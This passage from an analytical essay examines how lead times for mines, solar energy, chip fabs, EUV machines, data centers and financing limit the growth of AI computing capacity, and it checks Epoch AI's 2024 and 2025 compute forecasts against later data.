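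Readers of the note also raised mining as a possible limit. Companies can take more than ten years to find and assess a new deposit, then about four to plan and build the mine. A long lead time doesn't by itself rule out yearly doubling. If a mine takes three years to build, companies can prepare for three doublings by starting eight times as many mines as they currently need, but they would first have to find eight times as many deposits.

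Energy also limits how fast industry could grow. A solar panel takes roughly one to four years, depending on the technology, to generate the energy used to make it. An industry that ran only on such panels would take between eight months and three years to double, even if it used all its energy to make more panels. Better panels or other power sources could shorten that time.

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots eventually to be replaced by very small machines that could double in number in days or weeks. They base this doubling time on how fast animals such as fruit flies and rats multiply. Nobody has built such machines, so today's lead times can't be used to estimate how soon they could arrive.

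### The shortest schedule for a fab

Even very capable AI and robots would have to do some steps of building a fab in order, which sets a rough minimum on its lead time. This minimum applies to a fab that copies an existing process, with permits ready and every machine available when the crews need it.

Building a leading-edge fab takes 35 million hours of work. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* puts the construction workforce for one fab at about 6,000 people, who would need almost three years at 2,000 hours a year each. The same number of robots, working around the clock at human speed, would need 243 days, or about eight months, for the labor alone.

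Concrete probably wouldn't lengthen construction. Intel's fab needs about 600,000 cubic meters of it. Crews in Los Angeles poured about 16,000 cubic meters in less than a day for a skyscraper in 2014, and at that rate pouring the fab's concrete would take about 37 days. Concrete needs a month to reach full strength, but crews can usually build on it sooner, and fast-hardening cement already lets airports reopen repaired runways within hours.

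The order of work is harder to change. Builders generally work from the bottom up and the outside in, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* explains. Robots could overlap the stages more than people do, but they would still have to build the shell before the cleanroom.

| Stage | Today | Rough minimum | Basis of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations, shell and cleanroom | 13–24 months | 8 months | 6,000 robots working around the clock |
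| Machines and first wafers | 9–12 months | 4 months | 3 months to rebuild and test an EUV machine, 5 weeks for a wafer |
| Ramp | 12–24 months | 4 months | 3 more passes of wafers at 5 weeks each |
| Total | 34–60 months | 16 months | |

A wafer would take five weeks if each of its 70 layers took half a day. That is a third of the time in the earlier example and would require a fab with almost no queues. The ramp estimate depends on AI removing half of the defects with each pass. Standard reliability tests take about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, but engineers can run them while other wafers are in production.

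These figures are guesses, and a real project would run into problems that add months. Even so, they suggest that today's fabs take two to four times as long as necessary. Some companies already plan to finish much faster than today's slowest projects. According to Semiconductor Digest, the industry group SEMI expected 18 fab projects to begin construction in 2025 and most to start operating in 2026 or 2027. Those are planned dates, though, and some of the 18 are simpler fabs.

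### The shortest schedule for an EUV machine

In the earlier mirror-polishing example, opticians who removed 80% of the remaining error in each pass would need ten weeks. Suppose coating and mounting the mirrors take another four. If AI halved the time for assembly and testing, this work would take about eight weeks at ASML and another eight at the customer's fab. With a week for shipping, the machine would be ready after 31 weeks, or about seven months.

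A chipmaker now waits 12 to 18 months for delivery of a lithography machine, and much of that wait is due to the queue of earlier orders. Installation probably takes another three to four months.

ASML couldn't double its output in seven months, because Zeiss would first need more measuring chambers and polishing machines. If those took a year to build, the first extra EUV machine would be working after 19 months, and the chips it printed would be ready two or three months later. Robots could build the fab in the meantime. The whole chain would take almost two years, even if most steps took close to their minimum time.

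If the industry put all its output into expansion and r were 1, the formula for growth with a lead time implies that chip production could then double about every 1.6 years, or grow by 54% a year. That is three times the growth rate the engineer expects and about half of Davidson and Hadshar's.

### More computing from the same wafers

AI can also increase computing capacity by designing better chips that existing fabs can make. If wafer output grows by 14% a year and better designs raise the computing from each wafer by 30% a year, the total computing added each year grows by 48%. If AGI raised wafer growth to 18%, the most the engineer expects, the total would grow by 53%. If AGI instead doubled the yearly gain from design to 60%, the total would grow by 82%, with no more fabs than in the first case.

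Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better within the current technology, and perhaps a million times better if they approached the physical minimum energy for a calculation. Designers could get part of this gain from existing production lines, as Nvidia did when it made Blackwell on the same process generation as Hopper. Such a design doesn't need a new factory, though it still needs new masks and months of wafer processing.

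Finer chips need a new manufacturing process, which Wei says takes five to seven years to develop and put into production. AI could shorten the research, but engineers would still have to test each version on real wafers. Memory could also limit the gain from finer chips. A processor that calculates twice as fast may need twice as much data each second, and the extra HBM to supply it would have to come from factories that are already full.

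## Forecasts of compute growth that use lead times, and their record

Epoch AI has published two forecasts of how supply will limit AI computing. In 2024 it estimated the largest training run that the world's power plants and chip factories could support by 2030, and its estimate for power already looks too low. In 2025 it argued that longer lead times would soon slow the growth of AI companies' computing capacity. That slowdown has not appeared so far, but it is too early to rule it out.

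### The 2024 forecast of what supply would allow

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether AI developers could keep increasing the computing used in their largest training runs about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or basic calculations, would probably be feasible by then. This is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

The table gives the limits it considered. An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one of Nvidia's H100 chips.

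| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several American sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one company's run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum time for each training step | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

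Epoch AI expected power to become the main limit first, followed by chips. To estimate the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a less precise number format to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

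To estimate the supply, it assumed that American data centers would grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 in 2030. Other uses would take 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. The largest AI company would have a third of that, or 10 gigawatts, and could use 8 of them for a single run.

OpenAI now expects to have that much about three years sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. And if Patel is right that American data centers will add 20 gigawatts in 2026, the additions in that year alone will equal two thirds of the AI total forecast for 2030. The estimate was too low mainly because it was based on the assumption, which Epoch AI called conservative at the time, that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were predicting.

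The chip forecast has held up better. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year. The computing power of new AI chips has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. If computing per unit of silicon rose by a third each year, silicon output has grown by about 90% a year, near the top of the forecast range.

Epoch AI also calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require a worldwide stock of about 100 million H100-equivalents, assuming one company could get a fifth of them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in 2027.

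Training runs have followed the trend more closely than supply has. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times GPT-4's total, and Grok 4 came out a little over two years after GPT-4, so training compute grew about fourfold a year. It would have to grow about threefold a year from there to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Companies have disclosed little about newer models, so some have probably used more compute than Grok 4. At the ratio Epoch AI used, a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents could already support a run about 20 times as large as Grok 4's. If companies miss the 2030 figure, it may be because they preferred to use their chips to serve customers and run experiments.

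### The 2025 argument about lead times

In its 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that investors would not pay for a thousandfold increase in computing all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024. Epoch AI argued that investors would instead pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the new systems earned once in use, and then decide on the next increase. Each increase would also take longer to build than the last, so the wait before each decision would grow.

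| What an AI company has to do to expand | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million–1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade an existing fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

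Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

The essay is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but near the end it gives eight months and adds that four months is plausible. A straight line through the midpoints in the table, with renting placed at $30 million, rises by about a year per tenfold increase, or about nine months without the new fab. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on the last row, the new fab, which TSMC would build for many customers and not for one AI company.

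### How to get to 2035

Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, which takes 5.3 years at 2.2-fold a year (ln 67 ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3). Counting from mid-2025, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in late 2030. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, the lead time would be 1.8 years longer at the end than at the start. Adding those 1.8 years once moves the date only to the second half of 2032.

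Epoch AI says the delays "accumulate" but gives no formula. One way to get close to its date is to add the extra lead time at every step. On a logarithmic scale, each 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so it lengthens the lead time by about a third of a year. The first step takes 1 year, the second 1.34, the third 1.68, the fourth 2.03 and the fifth 2.37. The remaining growth takes another 0.9 years, for a total of 9.3.

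| How the extra lead time counts | At a year per tenfold | At eight months per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Late 2030 | Late 2030 |
| Once, at the end | Second half of 2032 | Early 2032 |
| Again at every step | Late 2034 | Mid-2033 |

The 2035 date can be roughly reproduced, but only by assuming that the company finishes each step before starting the next. Even before the essay, OpenAI had many projects under way at once, most of them run by its cloud suppliers. Its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that. It could triple its capacity every year only because the projects overlapped, since the essay's table lists two to three years for a project of the size it had reached.

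If companies overlap their projects and order early enough, longer lead times need not slow their growth. Any delay then depends on whether anyone will pay for the next project before the previous one has earned anything.

### Investors who paid before the returns arrived

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt for this program. Investors arranged much of that debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged.

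About $34.5 billion of the debt is for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover up to $29 billion of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders without this protection charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The other $15.2 billion is for five data centers, and Google would cover part of those lenders' losses if the rent stops.

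The lenders pay in stages, as the 2025 essay predicted. But they release the money as the equipment arrives, in about 16 installments over a little more than a year, without waiting to see a profit. Revenue from existing data centers also gives them some evidence of demand before a new one opens. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026.

This is strong evidence against the essay's premise at the scale of $50 billion, but weak evidence at $1 trillion. Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited amounts, and one bad year for AI revenue could make lenders far more cautious. Based on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, The Information reports that capital, rather than computing, is becoming the main bottleneck. These companies borrow heavily to buy chips, so they would notice a shortage of capital early, but they also want to attract more of it.

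### How fast capacity has grown

Epoch AI measures growth in several ways, and the results differ because they cover different periods and different things.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips | Since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 2025 | About 3× |
| Computing power of all AI chips | Latest year, published November 2026 | 2.6× |
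| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Largest data center, by computing power | Since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Largest data center, by electrical power | Since mid-2024 | 2.3× |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | Published November 2026 | 3× |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 | 4× |

The surge in sales in 2023 can explain why growth has fallen to 2.6-fold from the 3.3-fold average that Epoch AI gives for the years since 2022, so the fall may not be the predicted slowdown. Suppose the world has two units of chips, one of them sold in the past year, and yearly sales then grow sixfold once and 2.5-fold every year after that. The total grows fourfold in the first year, 2.9-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third, even though sales growth is steady after the first year. Epoch AI found some signs that sales growth is slowing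 further, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet contributed to the company's sales in the quarter that ended in July.

Growth in OpenAI's spending has sped up. The essay based its 2.2-fold growth rate on spending of about $6 billion a year in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. If the delays added up in the way that leads to late 2034, growth should have slowed to about 1.8-fold in the second year, but it was around threefold, according to Epoch AI. One year can't refute a forecast for 2035, particularly since the longest lead times apply to investments several times larger than OpenAI's. But the essay forecast that growth would start slowing soon.

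The computing capacity of the largest data center has also grown an estimated 3.3-fold a year. xAI's first Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus had about 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The growth rate is based on only ten data centers, each the largest of its time, and it could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1 because of errors in their estimated sizes and dates.

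There is no systematic record of how often such projects finish on time, but a few can be checked against what Epoch AI wrote in 2025. Crusoe planned to expand its site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts by 2026. By late May 2026 it had about half of the computing power planned for November, so it was roughly on schedule. Meta's Hyperion is now expected earlier than before. In 2025 Epoch AI expected it to be completed in late 2029 or 2030, while the June 2026 data include a projection of 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by the start of 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of construction, but the 2026 projection is for more than three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2, the largest site in 2026. Epoch AI warns that planned sites are more likely to open late than early.

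It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A pause in the growth of the largest site is weak evidence about total growth, because companies can keep adding capacity at other sites. Epoch AI's list in June contained only about a quarter of the world's operating AI computing power.

The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This spending is growing by about 70% a year. In June, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of five of these companies to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

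A shortage of money could therefore cause the slowdown that the essay attributed to lead times. Epoch AI calculates that once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the industry's chips, fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. If investment started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's current economic output. Few investors would pay for that unless AI had already begun to speed up economic growth greatly.

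### The shifting bottleneck

| Period | Tightest constraint | What eased it, or might |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Advanced packaging | New TSMC packaging lines |
| 2024–2025 | Power and powered buildings | On-site generation, early orders |
| 2026 | Memory and leading-edge logic | Wafers from phones, converted lines, new fabs from 2027 |
| 2028–2029, predicted | EUV machines | Faster assembly, faster machines |

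The periods overlap because different companies ran short of different things. Epoch AI says logic wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023. It dates the worst of the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, later than some accounts do. Spending also shifted toward memory, which rose from 52% to 63% of what the main designers spent on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI.

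Packaging is the clearest case of a supplier beating its own plan. TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month with CoWoS at the end of 2023 and aimed for about 34,000 a month by the end of 2024. It also planned to increase capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would have given about 54,000 a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is 66,000. Power followed a similar pattern, and ASML's plans for EUV machines now exceed Patel's forecast.

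These cases suggest that forecasts are systematically too low when they treat suppliers' published plans as a ceiling. Forecasters often start from those plans, but suppliers base them on the demand they expect and raise them when orders arrive.

There were still shortages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026 and that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI expects a wider shortage soon if demand keeps growing as it has, and expects many users to move to smaller, cheaper models. Capacity might have grown faster than 2.5-fold a year without these bottlenecks. Forecasts of scarcity were mostly right, and the ones that went wrong treated a scarce input as a fixed limit on growth.

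The way past shortages eased is also an uncertain guide to the next few years, because the ones that were easiest to fix eased first. TSMC could add packaging lines in about a year, and AI companies could buy small generators, but making more memory requires new fabs, and making more EUV machines requires more mirrors from Zeiss. The shortage of EUV machines is therefore more likely to last than the packaging shortage was, even if it starts later or turns out milder than Patel predicts.

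### What a forecaster can watch now

The table lists signs of how fast capacity will grow. The horizons are rough and follow from the lead times of each step.

| Sign | How far ahead it looks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPU rental prices, usage limits | Not at all, but shows a current shortage | Demand can change quickly |
| Chip sales, shipments and imports | 1–2 quarters | Buyers may store chips |
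| Finished data center roofs in satellite images | About 5 months | Chips or power may be late |
| Cleared sites and building permits | 1–2 years | Owners can delay or cancel |
| Debt and leases for chips and buildings | 1–2 years | Lenders can stop later installments |
| New memory and logic fabs | 2–4 years | Ramps vary |
| EUV deliveries | About 1 year | Faster machines distort the count |
| EUV orders | 2–3 years | Some customers ask for more than they need |
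| Turbine orders and reservations | 5 years or more | Many serve other customers |
| Grid connection requests | 5 years or more | Most never lead to a project |

Chip sales are the most reliable of these for the next few months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* tracks sales and customs records, and its latest figures show little sign of a slowdown. The computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Part of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful chip, so it won't recur every quarter. Satellite tracking has improved, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered about 44% of the world's AI computing power.

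Prices and order backlogs help distinguish the possible causes of a slowdown. If lead times are the cause, chip sales will grow more slowly while GPU rental prices rise and suppliers' queues lengthen. If investors lose confidence, rental prices will fall, reservations will lapse and lenders will charge more than the 8.5% they charged on Anthropic's unprotected debt. In late 2026 most of the evidence pointed to scarce supply, since rental prices had risen and ASML, Micron and the turbine makers had more orders than they could fill.
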